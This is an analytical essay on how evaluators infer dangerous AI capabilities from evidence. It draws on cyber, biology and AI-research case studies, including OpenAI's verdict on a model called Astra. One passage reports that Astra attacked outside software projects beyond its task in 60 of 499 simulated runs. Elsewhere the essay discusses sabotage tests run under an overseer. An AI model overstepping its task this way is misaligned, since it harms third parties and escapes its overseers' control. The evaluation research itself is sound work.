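A Bayesian network can represent the leak if its builder adds a node for it. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, a ratio of 4. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the answers leaked, and a leak would make any model score high enough to be flagged, the ratio falls to about 2. If investigators confirm the leak, it falls to 1. But the builder must first think of the leak and estimate its probability, whereas a critic can raise an unexpected objection before anyone knows how likely it is.

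Researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. In *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation*, Riveret, Baroni and colleagues (2017) note that most formal systems of argument cannot compare how credible rival conclusions are, and they describe two ways to add probabilities. The "constellations" approach gives probabilities for which arguments belong in the debate. In the example above, the objection that the answers leaked has a 25 per cent chance of belonging, so the argument from the test score survives with a probability of 75 per cent if it faces no other objection. An argument can survive and still have a false conclusion, so 75 per cent is not the probability that the model is dangerous. The "epistemic" approach gives probabilities for whether people should accept the arguments.

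The framework by Riveret and colleagues covers both kinds of uncertainty and extends them from arguments to the statements they support. It leaves open how to interpret the probabilities, and evaluators would still have to find out how often answers leak. A simpler combination is already possible, because some theorists of legal argument treat a probability estimate as another claim that people can challenge. An evaluator could publish a range with the reasons for each prior and likelihood ratio, and critics could dispute a particular number and propose another.

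## How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra's cyber capability

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that its next model, Astra, had a dangerous capability to announcing that it did. The company gave its reasons on both dates, so the case is a good test of the four views. It is also a favourable case, because much of the evidence is direct. But the verdict still relies on an inference, because OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into only a few systems and the verdict extends that result to the many they did not test.

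### Two ways to reach the Critical level

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level above High. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions.

The first requires the model to be able to produce, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. An exploit is a working method of attacking a system through a flaw, and a hardened system has extra defences.

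Under the second, the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

The first condition concerns the range of exploits a model can write, and a model could meet it in a laboratory without carrying out a whole attack. The second requires completing an attack, which a model could do without finding any zero-days if its plan was new. Neither condition specifies how often the model must succeed, and the first doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

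### The warning of 7 August

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It called the evaluations preliminary and gave no scores. It also said that Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face the month before.

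OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing. It had taken precautions on similar grounds with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, though at the High level.

OpenAI had not described a demonstration of the capability, so someone who accepts only demonstrations would have considered it unproven. The Hugging Face attack would not have changed this, because other models carried it out. Someone looking for converging evidence would have had to suspend judgement. OpenAI mentioned two kinds of evidence, but an outsider could not tell whether the experts had tested Astra themselves or had only read the same evaluation results.

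The announcement fits the presumptive view best. Strong early results were a specific warning sign, and OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting to confirm them. Someone who prefers probabilities would have wanted a figure, because "cannot rule out" could mean a 5 per cent chance or a 95 per cent chance. An outsider could only have guessed the figure, but even a low one might have justified the pause, which did little harm compared with a serious attack.

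### The case for the verdict

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. The company said this meant the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording is close to the first condition, but it replaces "hardened" with "well-protected" and omits the word "critical" and the phrase about severity.

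The table sets out the argument as a key list, the first step in Wigmore's method, and gives the generalisation that justifies each inference. Evidence counts as direct here if someone observed Astra doing what entry 10 describes. Entries 7 and 8 come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published two days after the verdict.

| No. | Proposition | Role in the argument | Generalisation |
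|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws | Circumstantial; supports 4 | A model that can exploit many old flaws can usually exploit a new one that someone describes to it |
| 2 | Astra may have learned about those flaws in training | Undercuts the step from 1 to 4 | A model can often recall published details of an old flaw |
| 3 | Astra did much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 recently disclosed flaws | Circumstantial; supports 4 and answers 2 | A model cannot recall what nobody had published when its training data ended |
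| 4 | Astra can write exploits for newly disclosed flaws in a browser component | Interim conclusion; supports 10 | A model that can exploit flaws it is told about can usually exploit flaws it finds |
| 5 | During the test in 3, Astra found and used two unknown flaws | Direct; supports 10 | A model that does something difficult unaided is able to do it |
| 6 | Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer | Direct; supports 10 | As for 5 |
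| 7 | That copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections | Undercuts the step from 6 to 10 | An attack that beats weak defences often fails against strong ones |
| 8 | Astra then succeeded against the official release | Direct; supports 10 and answers 7 | As for 5 |
| 9 | Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system | Direct; supports 10 | As for 5 |
| 10 | Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in a few hardened systems without expert guidance | Interim conclusion; supports 11 | A model that can break into a few hardened systems can usually break into many |
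| 11 | Astra can do so in many hardened real-world critical systems | Final conclusion | |

OpenAI trained Astra, ran all of these tests, wrote the threshold and decided whether the model had met it. The company had some reason not to exaggerate Astra's capability, since the verdict obliged it to add safeguards and it had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. But Hamiel's point about publicity applies here too, because a company can gain from a model that sounds formidable.

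### What the perfect score was worth

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the eventual fix, and has to produce a working exploit. The scoring gives partial credit for progress. According to OpenAI, a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, so a score of 100 per cent does not mean Astra succeeded on every attempt.

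Astra's score may also partly reflect memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different old flaw in the same software, and succeeded by using that one. The possibility of such recall makes the score weaker evidence of what Astra can do with flaws it has not seen. OpenAI warned in the system card that the ExploitBench results might be inflated for this reason. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 100 per cent score among the model's achievements.

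Astra did much worse on ExploitGym, a stricter benchmark and the one the agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It scored 42.4 per cent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, and a model gets credit only for a complete exploit that a separate judge confirms used the intended flaw. The rule about the intended flaw probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since ExploitGym also covers other kinds of software and gives no credit for partial progress. Still, someone who saw only the perfect score would have had a very different idea of the model.

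To address the worry that test answers had leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench, which it calls an internal port, with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the training data ended. Astra wrote complete exploits far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and with much less output. This answers the objection well, provided OpenAI is right about when the training data ended. Astra might still have remembered general techniques for attacking V8, but human experts rely on those too, and they are part of the ability being tested.

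The two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during this test are better evidence than its score. The first condition is about zero-days, and a model could be excellent at exploiting flaws that people describe to it but poor at finding new ones itself. If these two were as new as OpenAI believed, no leaked answer could have described them. OpenAI was reporting them to V8's maintainers when it announced the verdict.

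The internal port does not broaden the evidence, however, because the old flaws, the new flaws and the two zero-days were all in the same piece of software. Entries 1, 3 and 5 therefore amount to little more than one independent line of evidence for the claim about "many" systems.

### What the experts watched

The expert-led assessments come closest to direct evidence for the first condition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra an initial goal, the source code of a widely used product, and ordinary research tools. They could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 subagents at once.

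Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the security protections in the public version. This was another undercutting defeater, since the success no longer showed that Astra could beat a fully protected browser. The experts asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

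Asking Astra to try again was a human intervention, but a slight one, because the experts changed the target without suggesting how to attack it. OpenAI did not name either product, in case some systems still had the flaws. This was a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the tests or judge how well defended the targets were.

### From a few targets to many

Entry 10 is well supported. The inference from it to entry 11 could still be wrong, because Astra might really have broken into the browser and the operating system but still fail against most other hardened systems.

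Two successes establish little about the range of hardened systems Astra can break into. If it could break into only half of them, it would still succeed against both of two randomly chosen systems a quarter of the time, and OpenAI didn't choose its targets at random.

The choice of targets both supports and weakens the inference. Security researchers have examined browsers and operating systems for decades, and the makers of these products spend heavily on defending them. If Astra can find new flaws there, it should find them more easily in software that fewer people have checked. But researchers have also published a great deal about how to attack these products, so a model may be unusually good at it. It may do worse against the control system of a power station, which may run on specialised software that outsiders have hardly written about.

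Astra also had the source code of both products, which an attacker often lacks. OpenAI has some evidence that this advantage may not matter much. In SRE-Bench, a test built from 19 privately developed programs, models have to work out how software functions without seeing its source code, which is only one step towards breaking into it. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

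OpenAI also tested Astra on more targets using Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software the company uses internally. All but one of the flaws in it were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed on more than half of the targets. Whether this supports the verdict depends on how one reads "many" in the threshold. Ten successes might well qualify, since the threshold doesn't require success on most targets.

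### How the four views would have ruled on 1 September

Supporters of the strictest view would have changed their position the most, since the evidence now included demonstrations. They could have accepted that Astra can break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, because experts had watched it do so. But they would probably have withheld the Critical label until someone had watched it succeed against a wider range of systems, preferably with outsiders present.

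I would be surprised if anyone looking for convergence had disagreed with OpenAI, 

since leaked answers could explain the ExploitBench score but not the discovery of unknown flaws, and a quirk of V8 could not explain the success against an operating system. OpenAI itself says that it reached its conclusion from the evidence "all together". The weak point for this view is that one company produced all of that evidence.

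The new verdict changed little for people who presume a capability until someone rules it out. Nothing since 7 August had ruled this one out, and OpenAI was already applying stricter controls. These people would have required the same safeguards even if entry 11 had remained in doubt.

Someone working with probabilities would have compared two hypotheses, that Astra can break into many hardened systems and that it can break into only a few. Suppose, for illustration, that the two were equally likely on 7 August, and that the later successes had a 90 per cent chance under the first and a 30 per cent chance under the second. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50 to 75 per cent. The ratio is modest because a model that can break into only a few hardened systems might also have broken into these two.

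### What outside testers added

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on a much larger set of real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had planted flaws in the targets, and Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system.

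| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so the predictions of difficulty were evidently rough. More importantly, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In Irregular's browser challenge, for example, the testers had switched off one of the main defences.

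This is the first rebutting evidence in the case, because it suggests that entry 11 is false. It is fairly weak, since Astra might have done better with more time or different tools, and OpenAI describes all such results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose a model that can break into many hardened systems were half as likely to produce this result as one that can break into only a few. The illustrative 75 per cent would then fall to 60 per cent.

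Irregular's tests and OpenAI's expert-led assessments also cover different parts of the first condition, which requires Astra to be able to break into many hardened systems. Irregular showed that it could break into many real systems that were not fully hardened, while OpenAI showed that it could break into a few hardened systems. Together, these results make it more plausible that Astra meets the condition, but they don't prove it.

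The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also contributed to the system card, mainly by testing Astra's propensities and how easily people could monitor its reasoning. In one simulation, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so these runs provide evidence of what it would attempt, but little evidence of whether the attacks would have worked. AISI published a post on this behaviour on 28 September.

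AISI's evidence about capability came in December, three months after the verdict. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received only an objective and devised new techniques to reach it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by Astra took about 43 hours and cost $429.

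Several features of the test also weaken its results as evidence of the model's capability. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

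Zero Energy nevertheless adds evidence for the second condition, which OpenAI's case in September largely lacked. Astra had carried out a new plan of attack against a defended network, given only a goal. A model needs to meet just one of the two conditions, so this evidence could support the Critical verdict even if Astra proved unable to break into "many" hardened systems.

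## Whether success on a test shows a real-world capability

OpenAI could defend its verdict on Astra partly because experts had watched the model break into working software. Most verdicts rely more heavily on scores, which means assuming that a model that does well on a test can also do the dangerous thing in practice. In biology, researchers have partly checked this assumption by giving high-scoring models to beginners in a laboratory.

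### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the ability people use it to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly. The same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. For example, a written virology exam may be a very good measure of what a model knows about viruses but a poor measure of how much the model would help a beginner.

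The psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished two faults in tests. A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, or its scores may also depend on something irrelevant. Tests for dangerous capabilities can have both faults. They often leave out hands-on skill and the messy conditions of real settings, and leaked answers or careless grading can raise a score without any gain in ability.

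If several tests measure the same ability, they should roughly agree on which models have more of it. The biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did not. According to Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Either the evaluators measured different abilities or something besides ability affected the scores, so any one of these results would have seemed clearer on its own than the evidence justified.

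### Leaks, graders and tidy settings

Developers often write new questions to deal with leaked answers, as OpenAI did after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Faults in grading get less attention, but they can be large. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shrestha, 2026) examines tests in which models write kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. The usual grader runs a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and accepts it if the output is close to a trusted program's. A kernel can pass and still fail when the input changes size, or return an ordinary number where the right answer is infinity.

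Shrestha applied twelve stricter checks to 2,638 kernels that one public system had accepted, and found 39.5 per cent of them broken. Roughly 1,600 passed these checks, so models can evidently write working kernels, but the acceptance rate overstates how reliably they do so. A loose grader distorts results more when real successes are rare. If it wrongly accepts 3 per cent of bad answers, a model that never succeeds will still score about 3 per cent.

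A test's set-up can change a model's score even when the grading is sound. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with proprietary supporting software but 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The higher score is the better guide to misuse if an attacker could get or build similar software. The organisers also cautioned that the puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world because they are closed and deterministic, meaning that the same move always has the same effect.

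Duvenaud's *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024) describes a similar difficulty from work with a team at Anthropic. A test of whether a model can mislead people may be trivially easy to pass if the people don't care about the answer and nearly impossible if they are experts. The team could not tell how much expertise a real attack would have to overcome, or even which part of it would be hard. Without a threat model that specifies both, a developer could get almost any score by choosing the volunteers.

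### The 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network is a closer proxy than a set of questions, because the model has to complete the 32 steps of an attack in order. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30 per cent success rate for the whole attack would require a 96.3 per cent success rate at each step, and a 60 per cent rate would require 98.4 per cent. A benchmark that tested the steps separately would show a gain of only about two percentage points, although the chance of completing the attack had doubled.

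Ten attempts are too few to measure that chance well. With three successes in ten, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Two versions that each had a true success rate of 45 per cent would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later results, in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over such a network, are better evidence of progress than the difference between three and six successes.

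The institute cautions that nobody was defending the network, which could matter a great deal over 32 steps. If a defender had, say, a 5 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each step, only 19 per cent (0.95³²) of otherwise successful attacks would get through. A success rate of 60 per cent would then fall to about 12 per cent. The test therefore supports the claim that these models can attack a poorly watched network by themselves, but it gives little idea of how they would do against an alert security team.

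### From the virology test to the laboratory

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and expert virologists scored 22.1 per cent. The result is still useful, even though newer models have replaced o3, because researchers soon gave o3 and other models to novices working in a real laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers that might have blocked an answer. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without guidance,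 and with a harmless virus, on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with the models and 55.3 per cent without. This difference was just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

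These results are evidence against the idea that beating virologists on a written test makes a model a good laboratory adviser. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask. A novice may also miss wrong answers that an expert would often catch. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on questions about assembling DNA, yet the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with the models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without them, but asked for the right ones about as often.

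The other explanation is that the participants used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, although much of the work depends on recognising things by sight. If poor use was the main problem, novices with more practice using AI might have done better with the same models. Heavier users did not succeed more often at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation, but people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

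### Why the trial does not show that uplift is absent

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw without models, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

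Bayes' rule shows how little the lack of a significant difference should change someone's mind. If the models doubled the odds, the trial would miss the effect 64 per cent of the time. If they had no effect, it would find no significant benefit at least 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about

0.64 / 0.95 = 0.67.

If someone had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, the lack of a significant result should lower their probability of a doubling from 50 to about 40 per cent. If they had thought a tripling and no effect equally likely, their probability of a tripling should fall from 50 to about 22 per cent. The actual counts, four versus five, are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling than the lack of significance alone.

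Other results from the trial suggest that the AI models may have helped. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher among participants with the models than among those without. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which gave them more room to choose a favourable method than a plan fixed in advance would have. However, they got broadly similar pooled estimates from other versions of the statistical model.

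The interval includes both a modest negative effect and more than a doubling, so the trial is evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models but doesn't rule out a benefit large enough to matter. SecureBio considered this Active Site trial large enough, but Hong and colleagues themselves call it underpowered.

The trial's results could overstate or understate what an attacker could do in a real attempt. The trial supplied a working laboratory, simplified the assembly of DNA and let people do the tasks separately, so an attacker would have a harder job than the participants did. But an attacker could use better models and have more practice at prompting them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

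Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without the models and 27 per cent with them. They were too optimistic about both groups and expected a benefit that did not appear. More than half of the participants without models did learn to grow cells, so it is also wrong to assume that nobody can learn laboratory skills from a screen. Even specialists evidently cannot estimate the link between test scores and practical help well, which is a good reason to measure it.

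### GPT-6.2 Astra and AI research

OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, which it calls self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. None of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reached it. In November, the company decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it but that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, had not.

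OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests the company used to assess this threshold and for results that were only informative. Mowshowitz lists five tests, two from an initial stage and three from a secondary one. The last column of the table adds an example of what each test leaves out.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do | Part of research it leaves out |
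|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs | Deciding which experiment to run |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a kernel that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output | Noticing which calculation is holding up the work |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy | Finding out whether the improvement also works for large models |
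| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at a given task, within limits on time and computing power | Choosing what to improve |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and predict examples it has not seen | Working on problems with no ready-made data or score |

All five tasks resemble work that research engineers do, and debugging real failed experiments is close to the job itself. But none of them measures how much more OpenAI's researchers get done with the model's help. To conclude from good results that a model has reached the threshold, we must also assume that models which do well on these tasks usually help researchers as much as a good engineer would.

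Mowshowitz calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump. He thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model. That experience is probably the most direct evidence available, since OpenAI's staff can see whether the model speeds up their own work, but it is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check.

Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored very close to GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, although the two differed substantially on several other tests. If their general ability is similar, the verdict on Astra probably reflects something more specific to research. That would partly answer the worry that every high score measures the same general skill.

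The individual tests still need checking. KernelGen's result depends on how the test decides whether two outputs are the same. A grader as loose as the one Shrestha examined would inflate the result, though OpenAI may well use a stricter one. Comparisons over time are also difficult because the tests have changed. For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI used OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. Only MLE-Bench kept its name in the new set.

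A human baseline makes a score easier to interpret. For *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a public version of the NanoGPT task and measured how much of the distance to the human record each one covered. Anthropic's Fable 5 covered 81.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9 per cent, so neither matched the best human result. Even a model that beat the record would have shown skill only on a problem that people had already defined and made easy to score.

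*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. This is compatible with OpenAI's verdict of "High", because a model can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But it is a good reason not to take "High" to mean that AI research has been automated.

### Calibrating tests against trials

SecureBio's proposal to calibrate cheap tests against a few good trials would replace an analogy with a measurement. Evaluators would estimate how the benefit to novices changes with a model's score, then use that relation to predict the benefit from a new model. For a model with score s, the quantity to estimate is

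u(s) = success rate with the model / success rate without it.

Hong and colleagues' trial provides only one rough value of u, because participants could switch between models with different scores. To find out how u changes with s, researchers would need to give separate groups models ranging from weak to strong. They should then predict the result for another model before testing it on people. If the prediction failed, the score would not be a valid measure of practical help, even if it measured knowledge well.

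The trial can also help researchers write better questions. They could give a newer model messages from the chat logs in which novices left out details and misused terms, then check whether it identifies what is missing.

Calibration is least reliable for the newest models, which are the ones evaluators most need it for. These models often score higher than any model in the earlier trials, so evaluators would have to extrapolate beyond the data from those trials. Evaluators also can't use scores to tell models apart once most models get nearly everything right. If a developer trained its models on questions like those in the test, their scores could rise without any change in how much they help people.

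### Irregular's capability levels

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes another way to turn scores into a capability level. Evaluators group their tasks by difficulty, run the model on each task several times, and plot its success rate at each difficulty. The curve usually falls from near 100 per cent on the easiest tasks towards zero on the hardest. The evaluators choose a threshold in advance, such as a 10 per cent success rate, and the model's level is the difficulty at which the curve drops below it.

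Irregular's results for Astra show how much the choice of cut-off matters. Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent, while neither solved any of the Elite ones. If the share of challenges solved is treated as the success rate, a cut-off of 10 per cent would put both models at the Hard level, although Astra solved more than twice as many challenges overall. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, Astra would stay at Hard and GPT-5.6 Sol would not even reach Easy, where it solved 14 per cent. Irregular accepts that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but argues that decisions often require one.

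The next step is to compare the levels with a threat model. Irregular notes that an attacker can usually reach the same goal through different combinations of abilities, each with its own minimum levels. A model poses the risk if it meets every minimum in at least one combination. For example, writing deceptive emails alone would not let a model attack a large company's network, but it might help a good deal if the model could also exploit flaws and move between computers.

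Irregular left setting these minimums to later publications, and it may be the hardest part. Duvenaud's team had tried to define danger as a combination of certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering, but could not defend the thresholds. It turned to tests of sabotage in more realistic settings, where an overseer checked the model's work. The team measured what happened in single interactions, simulated hundreds of thousands of them over a year, and worked backwards to a threshold.

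If a developer wanted at most a 1 per cent chance of a successful sabotage in 200,000 independent interactions, the chance in each one would have to be below about 1 in 20 million. Working backwards like this at least ties the threshold to an outcome people care about. But Duvenaud conceded that the tests were still "toy" in an important sense and did not show exactly where to set the limits.

### What would settle the matter

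For biology, the most useful next step would be a larger trial with several models of different strength and a published prediction for each. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without help, researchers would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could use fewer people by giving them more time or measuring their progress through the steps. A clear benefit would show that the model can help novices with those tasks. If researchers repeatedly found no benefit in trials large enough to detect one, they would have a reason to stop treating high scores on that test as a sign of danger.

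For cyberattacks, evaluators could run a model many times against unfamiliar networks while a security team tried to stop it. They could measure how quickly the success rate fell as the team's skill increased, and use those results instead of the invented 5 per cent.

AI research would be the easiest case to test directly. A developer could take a list of real research tasks, randomly decide which ones its staff may do with the model, and compare the speed and quality of the work. Asking the staff whether the model helps would not be enough. When Becker and colleagues ran such an experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now out of date, and a new experiment might well find a large gain. OpenAI could run one safely, since the researchers its threshold describes are its own employees.

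## Whether failure on a test shows that the capability is absent

Developers also draw conclusions from the tests a model fails. When OpenAI decided in July 2026 that no GPT-5.6 model had reached its threshold for AI research, it was in effect assuming that a model with that ability would have done better. Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for the argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Such arguments rely on the generalisation "if it had the capability, our tests would have found it".

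Inferring from a failed test that a model lacks a capability is an argument from negative evidence, so its strength depends on how hard the testers looked. In Walton's example, a man lost in the freezing mountains is presumed dead because he would have left some sign if he had survived. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 50 per cent likely that a model has an ability, and the tests never give false alarms. A failure lowers that probability to about 9 per cent if the tests would catch the ability 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 41 per cent if they would catch it 30 per cent of the time. A system card might report both failures in the same words, even though the second is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

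### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a model attempts a task 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If a model's success rate is above 4.9 per cent, it has a more than 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, evaluators need 299 such attempts without a success.

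| Failures, with no successes | 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 1 per cent rate fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Practically nil |

Whether 60 failures are reassuring depends on the threat model. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts would often fail all 60, yet that success rate may be enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts. A developer who says that a model "cannot" do something should say what success rate the tests have ruled out.

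Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn this reasoning into a one-sided statistical test. Evaluators choose a threshold rate p₀, run n independent trials and count k successes. They can claim that the true rate is below p₀ only if a model with a rate of exactly p₀ would rarely have k or fewer successes. A single success doesn't rule out the claim, but it increases the number of trials needed. With a threshold of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of error, evaluators need 299 trials if they see no successes and 473 if they see one.

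A test can also fail to show that a harmless model is harmless. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent is below the threshold, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of producing no successes in 299 trials. A test's power is the chance that it will support a true claim. Evaluators can increase power by planning more trials and allowing for a few successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version, in which evaluators check after each trial whether the results clearly fit one rate better than another, and stop once they do. When the capability is absent, this version needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average, but only in larger plans that allow for occasional successes. No stopping rule can reduce the 299 trials, because a model with a 1 per cent success rate still has slightly more than a 5 per cent chance of failing 298 times in a row.

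Developers usually test for several capabilities, which gives them more chances to be wrong. If a model is exactly at the threshold on ten independent capabilities, and each test has a 5 per cent risk of wrongly clearing it, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one test will do so. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of capabilities, so with ten of them each test would need 528 straight failures to support a claim that the model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. The Simes correction is easier to satisfy because it ranks the results and applies the strictest limit only to the strongest one.

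Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them. The models may still have lacked the abilities, but the evaluations could not support such strong claims. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi inferred the thresholds from the policy claims, so a developer could argue that it had meant a higher rate. Stating the rate before the test would prevent that dispute.

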